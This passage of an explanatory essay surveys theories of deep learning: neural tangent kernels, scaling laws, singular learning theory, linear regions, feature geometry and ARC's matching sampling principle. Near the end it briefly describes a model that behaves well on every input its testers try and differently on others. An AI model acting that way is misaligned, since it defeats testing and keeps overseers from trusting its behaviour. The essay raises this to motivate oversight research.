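where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at the start of training. The function K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly learning about one input affects another. Since K never changes in a linearised network, the whole of training with squared error reduces to a form of linear regression, and the trained network's output at a new input is its starting output plus a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples xᵢ. In principle one can read off which examples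 produced an answer.

How accurate the approximation is depends on where the weights start. For the two-weight network, K(x, x′) = (w₁² + w₂²)xx′. If the product of the weights starts at 0.001 and has to reach 4, w₁² + w₂² grows from 0.002 to 8. The linearised network keeps it at 0.002, so it would take almost 350 time units to get halfway, while the original network takes 1.04. Now suppose both weights start at 10, and we subtract 100 from their product so that the output still starts at zero. For the output to reach 4, each weight only has to grow to about 10.2. This raises w₁² + w₂² from 200 to just 208, so the linearised network is almost exact.

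Theorists call the second kind of training lazy. It occurs in networks with extremely many neurons per layer when the starting weights have their usual size. Each weight barely moves, but the small changes add up to a large change in the output. Scaling the last layer by 1/width instead of 1/√width makes it smaller, so the weights must move much further to fit the data, and the neurons' activations change substantially. This is the rich, or feature-learning, regime, where "feature" means an internal feature. Simon and colleagues compare lazy training to a material flexing and rich training to one deforming permanently.

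In one experiment, a network of 200 neurons learns to copy the outputs of a network with three. Multiplying the learner's output by 0.1 makes its weights grow and gather around the directions of the three original neurons. When the factor is 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. A researcher trying to explain the network from its parts would find that they reflect the structure of the task in the first case. In the second, the weights are still close to their random starting values, so a search for the three neurons among them would find little, however well the network performed.

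Most of the paper's practical evidence comes from this analysis. Trying many step sizes on a very large model is too expensive, and the best step size for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. The feature-learning limit shows how to rescale the step size and the starting weights with width so that the best settings stay nearly constant. An engineer can then tune a narrow model and transfer the settings to a wide one. In the interview, Simon compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if one knows how stresses change with size. He says labs used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

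Researchers are still working out why the transfer works as well as it does. The theory applies to models of infinite width, while the width of a real model is much smaller than the size of its data set.

### Laws that hold across networks

Some regularities in training were measured before they were explained. Near a minimum, the loss in any one direction is approximately ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A gradient step of size η replaces w with (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away, so the distance grows without limit. With η = 0.1, this happens when the curvature is above 20. In experiments that trained three architectures on all the examples at once, the largest curvature climbed to about 2/η and hovered there while training continued, a state known as the edge of stability. Theorists can now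 explain why the curvature stops rising: the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. They have no quantitative account of why it rises in realistic networks.

The best-known regularities are scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes them as power laws by which the loss falls predictably as the model, the data set or the amount of computation grows. If the exponent were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the loss by about 11 per cent. Companies use these laws to decide how large a model to train. The laws are encouraging for learning mechanics because a quantity that depends on so much follows such a simple curve. But nobody has derived them, just as nobody had derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion before Newton. According to Simon and colleagues, we don't know why the loss follows a power law, and no theory reliably predicts the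 exponents in realistic settings.

A scaling law holds within a family of models trained in the same way, so a recent change in OpenAI's pretraining loss is easy to misread. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, plots the loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

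This graph has dates on its horizontal axis, whereas a scaling law has computation, data or model size. On a fixed curve, how fast the loss falls depends on how fast the logarithm of computation grows. If OpenAI had previously been tripling its computation every year, making the loss fall seven times as fast on the same curve would require computation to grow by a factor of about 3⁷, or 2,200, a year. That is hardly credible, so either the recipe improved or computation had been growing much more slowly than threefold a year. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, suggests both: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. He also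 reports doubts about the measurement, since the test sample is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into units between models, but he thinks the result is unlikely to be an artefact.

Recipes do change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. According to Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, some improvements help more as training runs get larger, which would change the slope of a scaling law as well as its height. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss is therefore compatible with every individual scaling law being correct. It shows that OpenAI's pretraining improved more quickly,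 but not why. It also exposes a weakness in scaling laws as a basis for theory, because they give no information about the next change of recipe.

The loss also does not determine what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but says it does not account for reinforcement learning.

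### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a neighbouring approach with different mathematics. Simon and colleagues regard it as pursuing the same goal. It builds on the work of the statistician Sumio Watanabe and asks which regions of parameter space are most probable given the training data, without following gradient descent step by step. For a region whose best parameters have average loss L on n examples, it computes a free energy of approximately

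F = nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term of the free energy is lower when the region fits the data better. The second term is a penalty for complexity, and the learning coefficient λ sets its size.

The volume of parameters in the region whose loss is within ε of the region's best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε decreases. A small λ means that many parameter settings do nearly equally well. In the two-weight network, every pair with w₁w₂ = s is perfect, and these pairs form a curve. The pairs within ε of perfect form a band around the curve with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. The classical count of ½ per parameter would give 1. λ is smaller here because moving along the curve doesn't change the loss, and large networks have many such directions.

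The formula predicts sudden changes as data accumulate. For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more complicated one has a loss of 0.48 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples their free energies are about 569 and 825, so the simple solution is far more probable. The free energies are equal at a little under 20,000 examples, and beyond that the complicated solution is more probable. Researchers in this tradition try to understand training as a series of such transitions, each adding some structure to the network.

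For a trained network, researchers use the local learning coefficient, which is λ for the neighbourhood of the actual weights. They estimate it by taking many small random steps around those weights, with a bias towards low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used related sampling to study a language model with three million parameters. They calculated how each part of the model would respond if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards legal text or computer code. The pattern of responses separated attention heads (units that move information between words) that continue repeated sequences from heads that store common phrases. This extends the theory from a single number for a whole network to the functions of particular parts, though in a tiny model. The argument still has a gap, because the free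 energy formula concerns probabilities given the data, and gradient descent may not end up in the most probable region.

### Learning as interactions between inputs

A rival programme bases its theory on the inputs. In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and Zhang (2025) ask whether interactions between inputs can serve as a first-principles explanation of a deep network and of how it learns. An interaction is the part of the output that a group of inputs produces together, beyond what its smaller groups produce. Interactions are computed from the same quantities as the Shapley value. For the max network at (2, 1), the effect of a is 2, the effect of b is 1, and their interaction is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the three add up to the output, 2. Splitting the interaction equally between a and b gives the Shapley values again, (1.5, 0.5).

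With n inputs there are 2ⁿ groups, so a complete list is useless unless nearly all of its entries are close to zero. The programme relies on this sparsity, which would let a short list of interactions describe a network and changes to that list describe learning. Unlike learning mechanics, the list explains individual outputs. But as with Shapley values, every entry depends on what counts as an absent input, and none shows which neurons are responsible. The list describes what a network has learned at each stage, but a further argument is needed to explain why gradient descent added those interactions and not others.

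### Can a theory of averages explain one answer?

Suppose a bank's network turns down an applicant. Learning mechanics might one day predict how often such a network makes mistakes, given its size and its data, but that would not tell the applicant why it turned them down. *Quick Paper Review*, an outside assessment of the paper, makes this objection strongly. It says there is no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithms inside any particular network, let alone help audit one, and concludes that even complete success would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning.

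Simon and colleagues largely accept the limitation. They write that a map at the full resolution of the world would be of little use, and that a theory has to give up detail to gain insight. They propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability is its biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality is its psychology. Biologists rely on physics all the time, even though physics alone won't explain how an animal hunts. Similarly, interpretability researchers often assume that an internal feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, or that a mechanism is located in a few identifiable components. With a theory of training, they could work out when those assumptions hold and how the mechanisms form.

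The reply is reasonable, but most of the help it promises has yet to arrive. The objection is too sweeping as a claim about what such theories can do in principle. The two-layer network's score of 0.35 for a swimming canary is one answer by one model, and the theory explains it completely by showing that the network had learned what animals share before it learned how these two differ. The neural tangent kernel likewise traces a single output to training examples, and Simon and colleagues mention methods that use it for this purpose in larger models. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, is close to linear in the parameters. The canary is easy to explain because we know everything about the data, which consist of four items. Nobody has a comparable description of the text that a language model learns from.

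This has led some people to think that the missing piece is a theory of data. One commenter on the review argues that deep learning theory has become sophisticated but still explains little about the leading language models, so the important complexity must lie in the data. Simon and colleagues report that image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, which suggests that the data largely determine what they learn. The reviewer replies that the failure of one kind of theory is no reason to expect another to succeed, and that how a network generalises also depends on its own biases. Simon and colleagues want both theories and count the structure of data among their open problems.

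The reviewer's complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. The reviewer says that learning mechanics has so far mainly explained things people already knew, and that the one clear exception, the rule for transferring step sizes, can be found by experiment or from a simple model of linear layers. The reviewer contrasts this record with small models of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more internal features than they have neurons by giving those features overlapping directions. Those models use much simpler mathematics, yet they led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production. Simon and colleagues reply to such critics that partial theories already help with large models, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. That may be so, but it doesn't show that this particular programme deserves patience.

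They also consider whether AI will work out the theory before people do. They think AI is unlikely to do so alone, and expect breakthroughs to come from scientists working with it. Recent developments make this forecast somewhat less certain. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. They add that a theory humans can read would be valuable even if a machine had written it, because someone has to oversee AI systems unless people are willing to let them police themselves.

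## The case for describing networks by their geometry

Even a complete theory of training would leave open how to describe the trained network. One option is to describe the shapes it forms. A network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and its activations form lines, circles and curves in a separate space. Anyone with the weights can compute these shapes without knowing how the network learned. Researchers who favour geometry hope the shapes are simple enough to understand while still describing the network faithfully.

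### Two regions for two numbers

Once we know which neurons pass their totals on and which block them, a ReLU network reduces to a single linear function. At (2, 1) in the max network, only ReLU(−b) blocks its total, so the formula becomes b + (a − b) = a. It stays the same for every input that produces the same pattern. In a larger network, the function within one region is

f(x) = Ax + c,

where x is the list of inputs. To find the matrix A and the constants c, one multiplies the weights and biases through the layers, with zeros in place of the blocked neurons.

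Each neuron in the first layer switches between passing and blocking along a straight boundary, a line when there are two inputs. In the max network, ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b) switch where b = 0, and ReLU(a − b) switches where a = b. These two lines divide the plane into four parts, each with its own pattern of active neurons. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) counts each part as a linear region. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) instead defines a region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the output is linear. By that definition the max network has two regions, because crossing b = 0 changes which neurons are active but not the formula for the output.

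Those two regions, which meet where a = b, describe the network completely. They are the two cases in the algebraic proof that the network returns the larger input. Unlike the attribution scores at (2, 1), this description holds for every input and doesn't require choosing a baseline or neighbourhood.

### How many regions a network can have

For one hidden layer with n neurons and d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

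Σ C(n, j), for j from 0 to d,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. With two inputs, one can see why by drawing the boundaries one at a time. The tenth line crosses the earlier nine in at most nine points. These points divide it into ten stretches, and each stretch splits one region in two. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, which matches C(10, 0) + C(10, 1) + C(10, 2) = 1 + 10 + 45. Ten neurons have 1,024 conceivable patterns, but most of them cannot occur. Even a hundred neurons in one layer make at most 5,051 regions when there are only two inputs. The relief is limited, though, because the sum rises to 2ⁿ once there are as many inputs as neurons, and a photograph has thousands of inputs.

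Adding layers can multiply the regions, because a layer can fold its input. The function ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It lays one half of the interval over the other, like a folded strip of paper. The next layer treats both inputs that produced a value the same way, so a cut it makes between 0 and 1 appears twice in the original interval. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and cut the interval into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons can cut it into at most 21. Montúfar and colleagues showed that a layer of n neurons can fold an interval into n parts, so L layers make nᴸ pieces. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a general condition for this growth: if every layer cuts each existing region into at least C parts, the number of regions is at least C raised to the number of layers.

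A network reaches the exponential maximum number of linear regions only if its weights are chosen carefully. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In the paper's experiments, the counts were also far below the exponential maximum after training. This helps the case for describing networks by their geometry, because a typical network has far fewer regions than the maximum, though it can still have far more than anyone could read.

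### Spline theory

A spline is a function made of simple pieces that join without gaps. From 2018 on, Balestriero and Baraniuk published work showing that many deep networks are splines. These networks are built from max-affine splines, each of which outputs the largest of several linear expressions. The max network's max(a, b) and a single ReLU's max(u, 0) are both examples. A layer applies several max-affine splines in parallel, and a network feeds the results of one layer into the next.

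The review *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how a network's layers bend these boundaries. A neuron in the second layer has a flat boundary in the space of first-layer activations. In the input space, the same boundary bends wherever it crosses a boundary from the first layer. The border between two classes, such as two breeds of cat, is a single flat boundary from the last layer that all the earlier layers have folded.

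The program SplineCam computes a network's exact regions within a flat slice of its input space. The reviewers show a slice through three training photographs for a five-layer network that tells Egyptian cats from tabbies. Each photograph has 4,096 input features, and even this small slice contains an enormous number of regions. Listing them all would not be a practical way to explain the network, so researchers study where the regions are densely packed and how steep the function is in each.

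These statistics can reveal changes that accuracy does not. When one network had just learned to classify nearly all its training images of handwritten digits, the slopes around those images had become steeper, so small changes to an image could alter the output a great deal. The researchers then kept training for about 37 times longer. The training error hardly changed, but the slice now had half as many regions, and nearly all of them had moved to the borders between digits. The function had become much smoother around the training images. Balestriero and colleagues do not know why the regions move so late.

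They also used the matrices to change the mix of pictures a face generator produces. The generator turns lists of random numbers into pictures, and each region's matrix A stretches the space of those lists by a factor of √det(AᵀA). Sampling the lists evenly therefore covers the possible pictures thinly where the factor is large. They corrected for this by sampling more often where the factor was larger, which did not require knowing what any region meant. StyleGAN2, a well-known generator, then produced 41 per cent more male faces without retraining.

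The theory's developers acknowledge that the formulas for the folds become unwieldy beyond two layers and that the analysis covers only some components of transformers. Researchers still build on the theory. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it as the basis for studying unusually large activations.

### Exact rules from regions

When a network has few inputs, its regions might provide explanations as rules. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, propose this for networks that control autonomous systems such as ships. To explain a decision, their program runs the network on the input and records which neurons are active. It writes one inequality for each neuron and adds inequalities requiring the chosen action to score highest. It then deletes every inequality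 that the others imply.

Suppose again that the max network scores applicants from two ratings, a and b, and that approval requires a score of at least 3. For an applicant with ratings of 2 and 1, the program would return 0 < b < a < 3. This rule is exact, because every applicant who fits it is refused. But it is narrower than the real reason for refusal, which is that both ratings are below 3. The network would also refuse someone with ratings of 1 and 2. The program removes only conditions that are redundant for describing the region, so it keeps conditions that make no difference to the decision.

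To explain why the network did not choose another action, the program first checks whether the same region contains inputs that lead to that action. Here it does, so the explanation is that a is too low. If it did not, the program would switch one neuron in the pattern, then two, and so on until it reached a region where the other action is possible, and it would report the inequalities that changed. This search finds the region with the fewest switched neurons, but a different region might require a smaller change to the input.

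Woods and colleagues published their code but report no experiments, so readers cannot judge the method on a trained controller of any size. By their analysis, a "why" explanation requires solving about one small optimisation problem per neuron, while a "why not" explanation could in the worst case require searching all 2ⁿ patterns. The rules also grow with the number of neurons, and each inequality can involve every input. The researchers doubt that people would find such explanations satisfying and want to test them with users and regulators.

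Approximate rules can be much shorter. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) replaces a trained controller with a simpler one that applies a linear rule in each of a few regions. In a standard test where a car must rock its way up a hill, the replacement behaved much like the original with only three or nine regions, the number depending on how far apart they had to be. A person can read three linear rules, but they describe the replacement, so a safety guarantee for it would not carry over to the original.

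### Concepts as directions

Researchers look for concepts such as an ear or a stripe in the space of activations, because inequalities over thousands of pixels contain nothing that resembles them. A layer with 1,000 neurons turns each input into a point with 1,000 coordinates in this space. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has its own point that successive layers move.

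According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, so moving a point in that direction strengthens the concept. Researchers have found directions for whether a statement is true and for the latitude and longitude of places. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two claims within the hypothesis, that every internal feature lies along a single line and that the activations at any moment are a sum of a few such features.

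Park, Choe and Veitch gave the hypothesis a formal version in 2024, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates. A language model scores each possible next token y after a text x by multiplying two lists of numbers, λ(x) · γ(y), and turns the scores into probabilities. If we transform the lists to

ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x) and g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀),

where A is any invertible matrix and γ₀ any fixed list, every score for a given text shifts by the same amount and the probabilities stay exactly the same. The angles, however, can change. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are only 53 degrees apart. The outputs of a model therefore do not determine the angles between its concepts.

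Park and colleagues define angles using what they call a causal inner product, which makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. A direction represents a concept if moving along it makes the concept more probable and leaves the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged. Consistent with this definition, adding the direction from male to female in the language model LLaMA-2 made "queen" more probable relative to "king", with little effect on whether the word began with a capital letter.

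*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Someone who treats all choices of A as equivalent can ask whether a concept has a direction, but not whether two concepts are perpendicular. Evidence for one hypothesis in the family may therefore be irrelevant to another.

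### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions, yet a language model seems to need to represent many more concepts than that. In the proposed solution, called superposition, the model represents concepts as directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The resulting interference is tolerable because few concepts are active at once.

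A network can lose less information by storing two features in one number than by storing only one of them. Suppose two internal features, x₁ and x₂, each equal 1 on one input in a hundred, independently, and 0 otherwise, and the network has only one number to store them in. It can store h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the two values as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The recovery is exact unless both features are active, which happens on one input in 10,000. They then cancel, and the network loses both. Storing x₁ alone would lose x₂ on one input in a hundred. Sharing reduces the average squared error, summed over both features, from 0.01 to 0.0002.

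Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained networks on this kind of task in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). One of their networks had to squeeze five internal features into two numbers and then rebuild them as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

When all five features were often active, training kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each active feature leaks into its neighbours at 31 per cent of its strength. A bias of −0.45 and slightly longer arrows reduce that leak to zero and still rebuild the active feature at full strength. The nonlinear step therefore lets the network use all five features despite their overlap.

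Elhage and colleagues could read the pentagon from the weights because they had chosen the five features themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, and researchers still disagree about how far the toy model applies to one. If it does apply, each neuron will respond to several unrelated concepts, so single neurons are the wrong things to examine. Many researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

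### Circles and curves

Some concepts do not fit on a line. The days of the week repeat, so they are easier to arrange on a circle. Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes by grouping similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles with the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues also needed a test for whether a circle is one internal feature. Latitude and longitude vary independently, so they count as two features. Dog breeds occupy several dimensions, but only one breed is active at a time, so they also count as separate features. If a circle's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0, and rotating the axes never makes the coordinates independent. The researchers call such a feature irreducible.

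To test whether language models use the circles in their activations, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. When they moved only the circular part of the activations to another day's position, the answers shifted towards those for that day. Small networks trained on clock-like addition also use circles, but Mistral and Llama were trained on ordinary text.

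Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between the days on the circle mean anything. In Llama 3.1 8B, they drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activations around it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed abruptly in between. In tens of thousands of web page extracts ending in the name of a day, the activations formed seven clusters with almost nothing between them. The days lie in a circle, but the model seems to treat them as seven separate states. Steering a model to a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday may therefore put it in a state that no text would produce.

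Anthropic's study of line breaks is the most thorough account so far of how a model uses a curved representation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of fixed width. A language model receives text only as tokens, so to determine whether the next word fits, it has to compute how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are and how long the word is.

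The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear formula could also predict the count well from the activations (R² = 0.985), so testing only for a line would have missed the curve. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a curve works better because it can keep neighbouring counts apart without very large activations or many dimensions. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a straight line would require either very large activations or very small gaps, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take too many dimensions.

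The curve also makes comparison easy. In a simplified version with a circle, the count i has angle θᵢ and the line width k has angle θₖ. Rotating the first by a small angle δ and multiplying the two points gives

cos(θᵢ + δ − θₖ),

which is largest when the count is slightly below the width. Certain attention heads in the model do much the same with the full curves, so they respond most strongly as the end of the line approaches. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain. Near the end of the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. That boundary ranked real cases well but not perfectly, with a score of 0.91 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

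Two interventions supported this account. When the team deleted the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse where a line should end and changed little elsewhere. When they replaced the average activations for the true count with those for a different count, the model's prediction of whether the line would break changed to match the new count. They also found strings of characters that interfere with the attention heads and disrupt the line breaks.

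T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download. It appeared in most of them, but usually in later layers than in Anthropic's model. Larger models did not always predict line breaks better. The largest GPT-2 correctly predicted 20 per cent of them, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64 per cent, perhaps because its training data contained more text with fixed line widths. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so the study does not show that these models use the curve.

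### Deriving the shapes

All of these shapes came from looking at trained models. A theory would predict them. The most ambitious attempt starts from axioms, as Euclid did. Yamaç, Duman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces*, propose four postulates about an ideal trained network:

1. It represents data as a union of several low-dimensional surfaces instead of one larger surface.
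2. It moves each input to the nearest point on that union.
3. It can do so by subtracting the part of the input that is perpendicular to the surface, which matches the skip connections in many modern networks.
4. It repeats the process at several levels.

Suppose the data lie along the two axes of a plane. A linear model can represent both axes only by keeping the whole plane, so it reproduces the point (3, 3) exactly, although no data lie near it. A network that obeys the postulates would move the point a distance of 3 to one of the axes, and that distance would mark it as unusual. Yamaç and colleagues think many errors on unfamiliar inputs, including the false statements called hallucinations, occur because models fail to distinguish points near the data from points far from it.

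The paper proves some consequences of its postulates. For example, if the surfaces are rotated, the new nearest-point map is the old one with a rotation before and after. But the postulates themselves are assumptions, and so is a central claim about angles. The paper states in its introduction that the surfaces must be perpendicular for the projection to be stable and unique, but later only conjectures that perpendicular surfaces emerge. Uniqueness, at least, does not require perpendicular surfaces, since two lines that cross at 60 degrees still give almost every point a single nearest point on them, though with less margin for error than perpendicular lines.

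The postulates are also hard to refute, because they describe an ideal that a real network can always fall short of. The experiments, which include detecting anomalies and restoring images with a purpose-built architecture, can show that the ideas are useful for design, but not that ordinary networks satisfy the postulates. Simon and colleagues accept assumptions about a network's weights only as a temporary measure, because a theory should eventually derive them from training.

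A narrower argument derives circles from a symmetry in the data. Suppose the similarity between two weekdays, judged by how people use them in text, depends only on how far apart they are, and is 1 for the same day, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. Then it can be proved with linear algebra that the best two-dimensional picture of the seven days is an evenly spaced circle in calendar order, which captures 75 per cent of the variation. Neighbouring days on this circle are 51.4 degrees apart. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees in Llama, so the symmetry holds roughly.

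Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples in their curve in a similar way. They simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by all the others, and the points settled into a rippling curve. In both cases the mathematics derives shapes from similarities. No one has yet proved that training a language model produces activations with those similarities.

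### Whether the network uses the shape

A serious objection is that if the statistics of text are enough to produce a circle, finding one is no evidence that the network computes with it. Engels and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 in which the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U-shape that had no causal role. Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2026 on models that arrange a cyclic concept in a circle but do not compute with it.

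The weekday circle provides another case, in which Llama represents the time of day outside the circle. Engels and colleagues had noticed that mentioning an early hour moves the representation of a day slightly towards the day before, and a late hour moves it towards the day after, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shifts but found that they were at most 6.3 degrees, and that a phrase such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then gave Llama sentences that broke off just before a time, such as the departure of a train, and moved the activations for the day halfway along the circle towards the next or previous day. This barely changed the predicted hour. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

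Specific interventions are therefore the right way to answer the objection. Deleting dimensions shows only that the model needs something in them, and with superposition they may also hold many other features. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters less for character counts, because those dimensions are in use almost all the time, which leaves little room for other features. Substituting one count for another is a stronger test, because the geometric account predicts which way the output should change, and random damage would be unlikely to produce that change.

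Such tests require researchers to know what quantity they are looking for. Gurnee and colleagues could label every position on their curve because anyone can count characters. They made little progress when they first looked for the mechanism with direct tests, because they were testing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They eventually found the right ones with the help of a dictionary of internal features. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

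## Reading behaviour from the weights instead of from samples

ARC wants a method that works even when a network represents something less recognisable than a character count. Its numerical test is whether the method can predict a network's average behaviour by deduction from the weights at least as accurately as running the network would, using the same amount of computation.

The max network passes easily, because its mean output can be calculated from its weights. Suppose a and b are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, ReLU(z) has a mean of σ/√(2π). The neurons ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b) therefore both have a mean of about 0.399, and these means cancel in the output. The third neuron receives a − b, which has variance 2, so its mean, and therefore the mean output, is √2/√(2π)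 = 1/√π, or about 0.564. The output's variance is 1 − 1/π, or about 0.682, so estimating the mean from random inputs would take about 682,000 runs to reach a standard error of 0.001.

ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. One AI system would label another's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. A search would look for the kinds of input on which catastrophes are most likely, and training would then make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. Sampling is too slow for this when catastrophes are rare, as in the earlier example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions.

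### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns a network M with parameters θ, a random input x and a randomly chosen question c, called the context. It holds that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the parameters has an explanation π, with these properties for any tolerance ε:

1. The explanation is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.
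2. The estimator takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
3. Its squared error, averaged over questions, is no greater than a sampler's: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
4. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may take as long as about 10,000 runs would, and its squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the output's variance.

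ARC added the context to close a loophole. If the only question were the network's mean output, the explanation could just be the answer, which is 0.564 for the max network. If the context is the value of b, the question becomes the mean output over all values of a for that b. The answer is 1.083 for b = 1 and different for every other b, so 0.564 is no longer enough. An explanation that the network returns the larger input would work, because the mean can be calculated from it for any b.

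The fourth property has no formal definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a working rule, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't examined resembles behaviour you have. Suppose a network takes 20 binary inputs and a rough analysis suggests a mean output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the mean as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2²⁰, about 0.0001, because nothing in the analysis connects those hundred inputs to the other million. If the network does return 1 everywhere, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which the estimator needs to reach the right answer. The rule guards against a model that behaves well on every input its testers think of and differently on others, though it looks perverse in this example.

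The principle requires the estimator only to match sampling because some facts have no deeper reason. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 binary inputs that outputs 1 on 49 per cent of input combinations. It may be that only the first ten inputs matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Even with an explanation of why the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, the estimator still has to go through those 1,024 combinations. ARC expects deduction to perform much better than sampling on trained networks, which should contain much more structure than this circuit.

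Because an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, a second version of the principle adds a program that watches training and builds the explanation as the network develops, using an amount of computation comparable to training itself. Winer gives another reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can learn more from the scrambled code than from the program's inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were like that, studying them after training would be hopeless, but a record of how they arose might still help.

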